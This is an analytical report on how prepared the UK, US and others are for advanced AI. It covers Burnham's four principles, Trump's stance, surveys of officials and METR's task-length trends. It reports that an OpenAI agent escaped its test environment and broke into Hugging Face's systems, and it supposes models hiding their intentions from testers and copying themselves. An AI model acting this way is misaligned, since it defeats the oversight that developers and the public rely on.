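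Burnham's tone had changed a good deal since the summer, and by November he was describing a danger that might be close. He had once said he had needed persuading to have a cabinet minister for AI at all (Khan, 2026, *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*). In late September he told the United Nations General Assembly that Britain would act as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). He also said that governments, rather than technology companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

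He gave the committee several reasons for changing his mind, according to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by one of its members. The day before, he had received a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. He had also been talking to the heads of AI companies, and said that some people in the industry now thought governments should intervene. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and AI tools had probably helped attackers disrupt the welfare department.

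The institute was more cautious than Burnham. It wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. But it said it was "highly uncertain" about whether capabilities would outrun people's ability to control them, and about whether AI could build better AI without human involvement. Burnham read these caveats aloud and then said that the prospect of self-improving AI had come much closer in recent months. He may well be right, but his own phrase, "tipping point", implies more certainty than the institute expressed in its letter.

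#### Four principles and a compact

Burnham proposed four principles as the start of an international conversation:

1. People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly by working inside the companies.
4. Developers build AI for good purposes, such as medical research, and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

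Governments could turn the second and third principles into law fairly easily, by setting a deadline for reporting incidents and giving inspectors a right of entry. The first depends on technical methods that are still imperfect, and the fourth is an aim rather than a rule. None of the four includes a penalty for a company that refuses. Liam Byrne, the MP who asked about AI, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and a transparency rule would have to settle disputes of this kind.

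Burnham hopes the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, will agree to a "Manchester compact" on AI. Britain leads the group in 2027, and he wants members to sign the compact at a summit that November, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

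The United States and China both belong to the G20. An agreement that included them would cover the makers of nearly all the most powerful models, but the group works by consensus, so either country could block it. *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that the White House has already warned members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules. Even if everyone signs on schedule, the compact will come almost a year after Burnham's warning, and governments would still have to put it into effect.

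#### Kendall's criticism

Liz Kendall, a Labour MP and former technology secretary, published a plan, *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026), on the same day as Burnham's evidence. She wrote that Britain will succeed with AI only if it is a top priority for the government, and that "this has not been the case so far". She supported the G20 plan but said that serious progress could not wait until the following November.

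Kendall expects AI to have far more profound consequences than Brexit. She recalled that every department had a Brexit minister when Britain left the European Union, and she wants each to have a named AI minister with a strategy tied to the department's budget. She accepts that AI will help to improve AI, provided humans stay involved. She also thinks AI's effect on jobs is arguably more pressing than the risk of extinction.

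Her objection to national bans is hard to answer. She argued that a British law could not deal with the worst risks, because the strongest models are American and Chinese and a lethal system could reach Britain from another country. Sobel's bill partly answers this by requiring ministers to seek a global ban, though they could fail to get one. The objection is weaker against the Sanders–Casar bill, which would apply directly to several of the leading developers.

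Kendall wants Britain to gain influence by building more of its own AI. She noted that American venture capital investment in AI reached $194 billion last year, more than six times the total for Britain and the EU combined. She suggested support on the scale of the £6 billion the government had promised to shipbuilding, and a target for public bodies to buy British technology. These measures could make Britain richer, but it is less clear that they would make anyone safer. A few successful British suppliers would not give ministers much say over how an American company trains its next model.

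She also wrote that Britain led the Industrial Revolution and "seized the benefits for our people". British workers did eventually benefit, but they waited decades for higher pay. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave a fuller account in a speech on 12 October, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He said Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little until the government appointed factory inspectors in 1833. There were only four inspectors for thousands of mills. A government that applied this lesson to AI would judge its preparation by its inspectors as well as its laws.

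### Win the race

Donald Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top economic and security priority. He says that slowing American companies would give China an advantage. On this view, a country is prepared if its companies stay ahead, and rules that slow them leave it less prepared.

Trump's language about the risks has softened since September. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026). He also posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, ABC News reported. He told the UN General Assembly, hours before Burnham spoke there, that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". Public worry was growing at the time. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that month, had written in a post viewed 175 million times that the people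 building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (October 2026). Setting up the group is some evidence that he thought the risks were at least partly real. His choice of an intelligence chief to lead it suggests that he saw AI largely as a matter of national security.

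In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). That month he discussed AI with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). Then, on 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

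Trump has moved from denying the danger to accepting that someone should manage it, but he still opposes strong rules. Public alarm and the talks with Xi are the most likely reasons for the change, although the only evidence for either is the timing.

The case for racing is stronger than its slogans suggest, but it is a case against one country slowing down by itself. Chinese models are only months behind, so American companies that stopped alone could lose their lead within a year. A country with a comfortable lead also has time for testing. If China accepted the same limits and each country could verify the other's compliance, neither would fall behind. "Joint guardrails" could mean such an arrangement.

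#### Europe and China

European leaders want to avoid depending on either rival. They held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November, the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe plans to build seven very large computing centres for about €30 billion and needs at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty.

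At the end of November, the EU's envoy for industrial AI warned that Europe risked falling further behind and proposed raising its share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030 (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy*, November 2026). The target is easy to check, but computing capacity is a poor measure of whether people will keep their incomes or whether anyone can stop a dangerous model.

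China's stated aim sounds more like Burnham's. According to Thorbecke, the Chinese government said in its account of the Shenzhen talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that neither government put this agreement in a written statement.

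"Human control" is popular partly because it can mean many things. Kendall would let AI help to build AI under supervision, whereas Sanders doubts that anyone could control superintelligence and wants to prevent it. A government could also use the phrase to mean that its own officials should control AI, with no say for independent experts or the public. Agreement on the phrase is weak evidence of preparation until leaders specify who may stop a system and who checks that those people can.

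### Resist alarm

Narayan argued throughout early autumn that talk of catastrophe had gone too far. On 1 October, PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported his complaint and his call for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism".

Narayan had given his reasons at the Labour Party's conference a few days earlier. When an interviewer asked about Coxon's warning on 28 September, he said that he took worried researchers seriously but was concentrating on today's risks. He named cyberattacks, AI tools that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, and models that go beyond what people ask of them. He said that one had to jump through "logical loops" that were "quite significant and severe" to turn these into a threat to human existence.

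This argument is reasonable but incomplete. If a catastrophe requires five independent steps, each with an even chance of happening, the chance of all five is only about 3% (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). But the steps may not be independent. A model that can hide its intentions from testers might also be good at copying itself to other computers. There may also be several routes to the same disaster, and even a 3% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of preparation. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the risk above 10%.

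In the same interview, however, Narayan said that testing was "clearly insufficient" and that countries had to "harden" their defences. Given his priorities, a country is prepared if it can withstand AI-assisted attacks and limit harm to the public, even without a special law against machines that do not yet exist.

His argument against such a law was weaker. He told the conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop the most advanced language models there. He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, said this overstated the law. Copyright law makes training expensive in Britain, but a developer can train a model lawfully if it licenses the material, and one that doesn't will usually risk a civil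 lawsuit rather than prosecution.

A shortage of data centres would not protect Britain from foreign systems either. Narayan made much the same point in his 12 October speech, saying that openly distributed models make it impossible to be "an isolated island". He also spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and promised to legislate wherever necessary.

His tone kept changing. On 24 October, as the government prepared to raise AI investment in the Budget, he warned that technology bosses must not be allowed to "let rip" (Hughes and Lloyd, 2026, *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*). By 2 December, two days after Burnham's evidence, he suggested that he was himself worried about human extinction, according to Lynch (2026, *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*). The institute's letter may have persuaded him. But British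 ministers are expected to support the government's position in public, so his change of tone is weak evidence about the size of the risk.

### Prepared by one standard, unprepared by another

In July 2026 Burnham made Narayan the first AI minister to attend cabinet and abolished the technology department (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*). Someone who thinks AI should be represented at the top of government could call this preparation. Kendall welcomed the appointment but worried that no dedicated department was left to support him.

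The four positions also lead to different tests for whole countries, and neither Britain nor the United States passes all of them.

| Test | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on superintelligence | No, and the government has not backed Sobel's bill | No, and the Sanders–Casar bill is stuck in committee |
| Independent checks on advanced models | Partly, since the AI Security Institute tests models but Burnham is asking companies to cooperate | Partly, through a body with a much smaller budget |
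| A lead in building advanced AI | No, since the strongest models come from abroad | Yes |
| Defences against present harms | Partly, with a new cyber security bill still before Parliament | Partly, with lawmakers asking Trump to restore a board that reviewed cyber incidents |

Britain has no general law on advanced AI, and people disagree about whether this counts against the government. Sobel sees it as a threat to national security. Khan sees it as a broken promise, because Labour's manifesto offered binding rules for the most powerful AI companies, and said of Burnham's plan that "principles are not laws". But Kendall counts Britain's "pragmatic system of regulation" among the advantages that made its technology sector the largest in Europe.

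The British government still intends to seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes sense if dangerous systems will come mainly from abroad and are still some years away. But if they arrive before November 2027, Britain may have neither an agreement nor a law in place.

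## What surveys show officials believe

Politicians may call AI an emergency because voters are worried, or play down the danger to defend the government's position, so their public statements may not show what they believe. Confidential surveys can get closer to their actual views, but few researchers have surveyed officials about advanced AI. The most detailed recent answers come from American national security specialists. The only data on members of Congress are counts of their public statements, and the surveys of British MPs and American local officials date from 2022 and 2023.

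### What national security practitioners expect

For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 practitioners more than 70 questions about AI. They ran the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

#### Who answered

Most respondents (87%) were serving or former US government officials. Their median experience was ten years. They included retired generals, former under secretaries and former senior directors of the National Security Council. The rest were outside experts, such as academics and people from private companies.

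The team invited people through its professional networks and then asked participants to suggest others, a method called snowball sampling, so the sample was not random. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 to anyone who finished. Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have felt some pressure to give respectable answers.

People who already think AI is important were probably more likely to be in these networks, and more willing to spend up to 50 minutes on the questions. 85% of respondents worked on AI's risks or opportunities as part of their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but the foreword suggests that the size of the sample kept it from leaning too far either way. A larger sample drawn from the same networks would have the same bias.

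The respondents' comments are further evidence that they are unusual. When the team asked what the national security community most misunderstands about AI, respondents often answered that their colleagues underestimate how fast it is advancing. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." If they are right about their colleagues, a random sample of national security officials would probably expect advanced AI later than this group does.

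The Future of Life Institute paid for the survey and was a partner in it. This non-profit also hosts the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The think tank says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and nothing in the results suggests that anyone altered them. Most respondents put the risk of human extinction below 1%, a result that a campaigner would be unlikely to invent. A funder can still influence a survey through the choice of topic and by affecting who takes part.

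#### When they expect AGI

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues defined an "AGI-like" system as one with "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains". This is stricter than many definitions of AGI, which require only that a system can do most intellectual work. Even so, 63% of respondents expected such a system by 2032 and 80% by 2035. The median best guess was 2032.

An "ASI-like" system, the survey's term for superintelligence, would significantly surpass people in all domains. The median forecast for the move from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, though twenty respondents said it would never happen.

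Buttigieg expected a transformation by mid-2029. The typical respondent expected AGI about three years later, and AGI could take years more to change the economy. Still, a government that began planning in 2026 for AGI in 2032 would have only six years, and a single committee's report can take nearly two.

The dates are less reliable than they look. For each forecast, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. These years should run from earliest to latest, but two respondents gave them exactly backwards and 17 gave them in some other impossible order. The team corrected the two reversed forecasts and kept only the middle year for the other 17. About one respondent in six had trouble with the format, which is a reason not to read much into a difference of a year or two.

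The other problem is that the forecasts may not be independent of those made by professional forecasters, which people who work on AI policy have probably read. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the two sets of forecasts are close, and take this as a sign that different groups can foresee the same leap. But if one group has read the other's forecasts, the agreement adds little evidence that the dates are right.

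A few respondents rejected the whole exercise. One wrote that AGI and superintelligence were not "useful constructs to inform policy", and others suspected companies of changing the definitions to attract investment.

#### Losing control

Respondents also estimated the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, and 87% of respondents put it at 10% or higher.

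Respondents disagreed widely. About a quarter put the probability at 15% or lower, and another quarter put it at 75% or higher. Answers clustered towards the two ends of the range, so few were close to the median.

Some of this disagreement may come from the wording. "Outside human control" could mean an agent that ignores its instructions for an afternoon or systems that nobody can ever switch off. Two people who expect the same future could reasonably give very different answers, such as 90% for the first meaning and 5% for the second.

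Of the respondents, 87% gave a probability of at least 10% to AI operating outside human control. Only 26% gave at least 10% to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050, even though that question covered a longer period. This suggests that many respondents think people could lose control of AI without millions of deaths.

Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who co-wrote the survey, exaggerated these results at its launch event by saying that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years (quoted in Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). The median estimate was 33%, so at least half of the respondents thought this would probably not happen.

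Respondents also worried more about misuse by adversaries than about loss of control. When they ranked their top three threats from AI, 72% included misuse, such as AI-assisted biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. Humans gradually handing over decisions to AI tied for third, at 39%. These practitioners' concerns seem closer to Narayan's list of present dangers than to Sanders' fear of escape, although the threats they could choose from were mostly deliberate attacks and gradual changes.

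#### How much risk they would accept

Respondents were asked to estimate the risk of a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050, and to say how high a risk of catastrophe people should tolerate for the wealth and power that leading in AI could bring. The most quoted result is that 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk at or above the level they find acceptable.

Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a definite answer to both. Both questions offered ranges instead of exact figures, and the percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

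| Estimated risk compared with acceptable risk | Respondents | Share of the 56 |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% |

The 61% is therefore 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey. Even if the 56 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, so the true figure could be a little under half. People who can name both numbers may also have firmer views than those who can't, and 24% of respondents said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level.

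Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the result accurately in their summary but overstate it in their discussion, where they write that most experts believe current risk already exceeds their personal threshold. Only 45% of the 56 experts put the risk in a higher range than their threshold, and the question was about the years up to 2050, not the present.

It is still striking that some people close to government think their country is taking more risk than it should, but not all of them want to stop. When asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% of respondents chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Only 12% strongly prioritised safety, which is at most 13 people, so at least 21 of the 34 who put the risk at or above their own limit did not choose the most cautious option. Some of them may think, as Trump does, that rivals would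 build the same systems anyway.

#### What the closing date means

The survey opened soon after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model appeared. It closed on 15 July, just before the news most likely to have changed respondents' minds. Six days later, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had escaped from its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed incidents of their own.

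The 33% is better treated as a baseline from before the summer than as a reaction to these incidents, even though the report came out in September and discusses them alongside the answers. A survey today would probably produce a higher figure, because respondents could no longer treat an AI escape as hypothetical. That figure might also be less meaningful, because on the loosest reading of "outside human control" the event had already happened by the end of July and the right answer would be 100%.

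### What members of Congress have said

Nobody has put such questions to Congress as a whole. The nearest substitute is *What Washington Says About AGI*, a count of what members have said in public, which Zephaniah Roe produced by having AI models read their statements. Roe published it on LessWrong on 16 January 2026, eight months before the autumn's alarm about AI.

Roe used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to search the web for each member's statements on AI and collect quotations. Roe then used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to score each member from 0 to 100 on several scales based on that material. One scale measured how "AGI-pilled" (internet slang for taking AGI seriously) each member was. The project cost a few hundred dollars.

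Claude found no substantial quotations about AI for 151 members, or 28% of the 535 seats in Congress. Roe judged that roughly 20 members took AGI seriously and named 21, just under 4% of the seats. The list has ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders, an independent. Several of the Republicans, including Pete Ricketts and Nancy Mace, talked only about the danger of losing a race with China. The members most worried about a risk to humanity as a whole were mostly Democrats.

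#### Why the scores are noisy

A language model asked to score how seriously a politician takes AGI assigns a probability to each possible score. Roe averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking a single answer. For example, if GPT-4o assigned a 60% probability to a score of 90 and a 40% probability to a score of 30, the member's score would be 66 (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30).

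Averaging removes some randomness, but a score of 66 looks like a moderate view when it is a blend of two incompatible readings of the same quotations. It also doesn't fix a vague scale. Some of the quotations Roe printed show how much judgement was involved. For Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, Roe chose a line saying that Americanism and "the transhumanist revolution" cannot coexist, which may not be about AGI. Brett Guthrie made the list for comparing AI with the dollar's reserve status, although someone could make that comparison while expecting AI to become only a very profitable industry.

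Roe acknowledged these limits. He checked every quotation in the post and a selection of the scores, found one minor error in a quotation, and thought there was "much more signal than noise". The count is good enough to show that few members were talking publicly about AGI at the time, but not to rank them.

#### Why silence is not disbelief

A member with no quotations might think AI is hype, or might be very worried but have had no reason to say so. Claude might also have missed remarks in a video or a local newspaper. Roe's figure would stay at 4% if none of the 151 members with no quotations took AGI seriously, and rise to 32% if all of them did. The true figure is surely closer to 4%, but we can't tell from this data how close.

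What members of Congress say about AI depends a lot on when someone asks them. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, describes a hearing on AI held by the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Members spoke about AGI with an awareness that, according to the newsletter, "would have been unthinkable just months ago". Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until people know it is safe. Some members may have changed their minds. Others may have held these views all along but lacked a hearing where they could express them, and members on committees for agriculture or veterans' affairs get fewer chances to do so.

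Politicians' statements can also overstate their concern. In a comment on Roe's post, a reader who works in policy warned that a politician can say "I am concerned" and then vote against every bill on the subject, because every bill has some flaw to object to.

#### The count in November

By the autumn, many more members of Congress were speaking about AI. On 11 September, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that warnings from Anthropic insiders had alarmed lawmakers, and quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency".

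In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) published a new count on 19 November for the Congress that takes office in January 2027. By this count, 42 senators and 120 House members, about 30% of all members, have made statements that take catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Claude again did the first round of grading. Amram then checked nearly every senator's grade but was less thorough with the House.

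The counts of about 20 and 162 aren't comparable, so they don't show that the number of believers rose eightfold. Roe measured whether members took AGI seriously, while Amram used a different scale to measure whether they took catastrophe seriously. A senator who worries that terrorists will use a chatbot to make a virus could get a good grade from Amram without believing in AGI. The counts also cover different people because an election took place between them.

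Some of the increase is probably real, since seven senators appeared on Roe's list and 42 did well on Amram's, and differences in grading seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. But in January, members who believed in AGI had a reason to keep quiet, because they risked sounding eccentric. By November the public was worried too, so a worried statement was much safer to make. The January count may therefore understate belief, and the November count may overstate it.

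Joining a group takes slightly more commitment than making a statement. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November with 26 founding members, citing the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason. Seven of the founders are Republicans, who joined although the White House opposes regulating AI. Two of the three leaders, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, were already on Roe's list in January. The 26 founders are about 6% of the House, far fewer than the 120 members whose statements earned good grades from Amram. Some of those 120 may not have heard about the caucus yet, but the gap is a reminder that making a statement takes little commitment.

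### Older surveys of MPs and local officials

In May 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 108 British MPs about AI in a poll commissioned by Appraise. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reported that 44% of the MPs felt optimistic about AI, while only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society.

YouGov's sample was small but matched the make-up of the House of Commons, so in one respect it is better than the national security survey. MPs did not have to be interested in AI to be included. With 108 answers, the 44% figure has a margin of error of about nine points.

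MPs' views also depended on how AI was used. According to the technology news site DIGIT, 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content, and 46% with AI deciding credit scores and insurance premiums. These were the current issues when ChatGPT was six months old and AI agents could do little useful work.

The poll is now mainly of historical interest because the 2024 general election replaced more than half of the MPs and changed the governing party. The poll's most useful result may be the 23%, because it shows how few of the people responsible for AI law felt they understood the subject just as Britain was deciding how to regulate it. Optimism is harder to interpret, since an MP could be optimistic because they expect AI to cure diseases or because they expect it not to matter much.

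*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) is based on surveys of 524 officials in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after the release. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about six points, so opinion almost certainly changed.

The officials' expectations turned negative for the period up to 2100, and 52% felt inadequately informed. An earlier survey by Horowitz and Khan mainly asked 690 local officials whether they wanted to adopt technologies such as self-driving vehicles and robot surgeons. By 2023, researchers were asking about AI's effects on society as a whole.

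Local officials can't regulate OpenAI or extend unemployment insurance across the country, so their views are weak evidence of what Congress will do. But their views do show how quickly opinion can change. Their support for regulation rose 18 points within about a year, which coincided with the arrival of one popular product. National politicians have since seen several larger shocks, but nobody has measured their opinions before and after any of them.

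### What can be compared

| Source | People covered | Date | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 US national security practitioners | April–July 2026 | 63% expected AGI by 2032 |
| Roe | Every member of Congress | January 2026 | About 20 spoke as if they took AGI seriously |
| Amram | Every member of the next Congress | November 2026 | 162 took catastrophic risk seriously in public |
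| *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* | 524 and 504 local officials | 2022 and 2023 | Support for regulation rose from 56% to 74% |
| Appraise | 108 British MPs | May 2023 | 44% optimistic, 23% felt they understood AI's implications |

These figures measure different things, so they don't show a trend. The 63% is a forecast from specialists who answered in confidence, while Roe's 4% is a judgement about what politicians had said in public. An official could privately expect AGI by 2032 and say nothing about it publicly.

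The results for MPs and local officials are the most comparable, because both groups rated their own knowledge. Many in each group felt they knew too little. The percentages still can't be compared directly, because 52% of local officials said they were inadequately informed, whereas 23% of MPs felt they did understand. The remaining MPs include some who gave a neutral answer or did not know.

The national security survey and the counts of Congress both indicate that concern about advanced AI is not confined to one party or a few eccentrics. The survey is much better evidence of what AI specialists around government think than of what politicians think. Only 17% of its respondents with government experience, roughly 16 people, had worked in Congress, whether as staff or as members.

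### What nobody has measured

No published survey since 2023 appears to have asked a representative sample of any national legislature how much it expects AI to change society, or how soon. Newer studies of legislators tend to ask how they use AI. COSAC, which brings together parliamentary committees on European affairs, sent EU parliaments a questionnaire about their use of AI tools for its *Forty-Fifth Bi-annual Report* (2026). Parliaments answered as institutions, so their replies don't show what individual members believe. *Artificial intelligence comes to the National Assembly* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news site Modern.az, reports how deputies there use AI, including one who received a wrong answer.

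Another approach is to measure how often legislators discuss AI. *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of AI* (Bar Siman Tov, 2025) presents data showing that parliamentary attention to AI has grown dramatically in recent years. But attention is a poor measure of belief, because a parliament can regularly debate chatbots in schools without any member expecting change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Campaigners who brief British parliamentarians learn something about their views, but the members who accept a briefing are probably more interested in AI than those who decline.

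Even the national security survey does not cover most of Buttigieg's claim. Its published results address when AGI might arrive and what could go wrong, but include no estimate of how much AI will change jobs, wages or economic output. Over a quarter of respondents mentioned material abundance or relief from work in written answers about AI's promise for humanity, though these answers express hopes more than forecasts.

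Researchers also know very little about how officials' beliefs affect what they do. Someone who thinks AI has a 33% chance of escaping control might support a pause, faster development, or neither. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same people about their expectations and about measures with drawbacks, such as a tax rise to fund unemployment insurance or a six-month delay for a new model, and then ask them again after the next major incident.

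Politicians are more likely to answer honestly if nobody can identify them, but researchers can compare their answers with their votes only if they know who responded. A trusted polling company could hold the names and publish only group results, as companies already do for other confidential surveys. Busy legislators might still hand the questionnaire to an assistant, or give the party line out of habit.

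These obstacles are manageable. YouGov got answers from 108 MPs in a single month in 2023, when far fewer politicians cared about AI. The same method would work today with better questions. A survey could ask MPs by what year they think AI will do most office work, how likely they think it is to cause a disaster, and how much public money they would spend now to prepare.

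## How large and how fast a change to prepare for

The size of the preparation gap depends on how large a change people expect and how soon, and serious estimates differ widely. On one set of tests, the length of the software tasks AI can complete is growing about tenfold a year. But economists surveyed last winter about AI's effect on the American economy typically forecast annual growth only about half a percentage point above the usual forecast. Both figures could be right, because the tests measure what AI models can do, while the forecasts cover the effects of a whole economy using them.

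### How fast AI's abilities are growing

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. To find it, METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to the model, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

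METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models' time horizons have reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

For a government, the important comparison is with lead time. Suppose a programme takes 18 months to set up:

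18 ÷ 3.6 = 5 doublings, and 2⁵ = 32

If the trend holds, the best models will manage 27-hour tasks when the government approves the programme and 864-hour tasks (about five months of full-time work) when it opens. The trend was slower from 2019 to 2025, when METR (2026) put the doubling time at around seven months. At that rate, task length would grow about sixfold in the 18 months between approval and opening, to roughly four weeks of work. Even on the slower trend, a programme designed around today's models would open when the best models are much more capable.

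The doubling time seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for several sources of error in the human times, such as failed attempts and tasks that few people tried, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error of that size would change the factor of 32 to between about 23 and 47. The horizons are much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could really be 12 or 62.

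Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which makes some of the early progress less impressive than it looked. The finding casts less doubt on recent progress, because difficulty rises more steeply after 30 minutes and the best models are far beyond that point.

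None of this measures economic effect. METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its test tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They suit someone new to the project, whereas an experienced employee knows the customers, the old code and what the boss will accept. Unlike most work, they also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

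A 50% success rate is also too low for most work. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer who can't tell beforehand which tasks it will get right has to check all of its work.

### From test tasks to real work

AI does noticeably worse when people judge the work as a client or manager would. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at tasks like these, but METR has only a few such tasks, so nobody can yet say how quickly.

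The difference arises because developers improve models by letting them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers, which works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had recently accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to check.

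In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI published data on how its agents perform on the company's own research tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They did well at checking on models in training but failed about three quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models.

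The writer and investor Ramez Naam used these data, and similar figures from Google, to dispute METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) looks at the length of task an agent can complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the real figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

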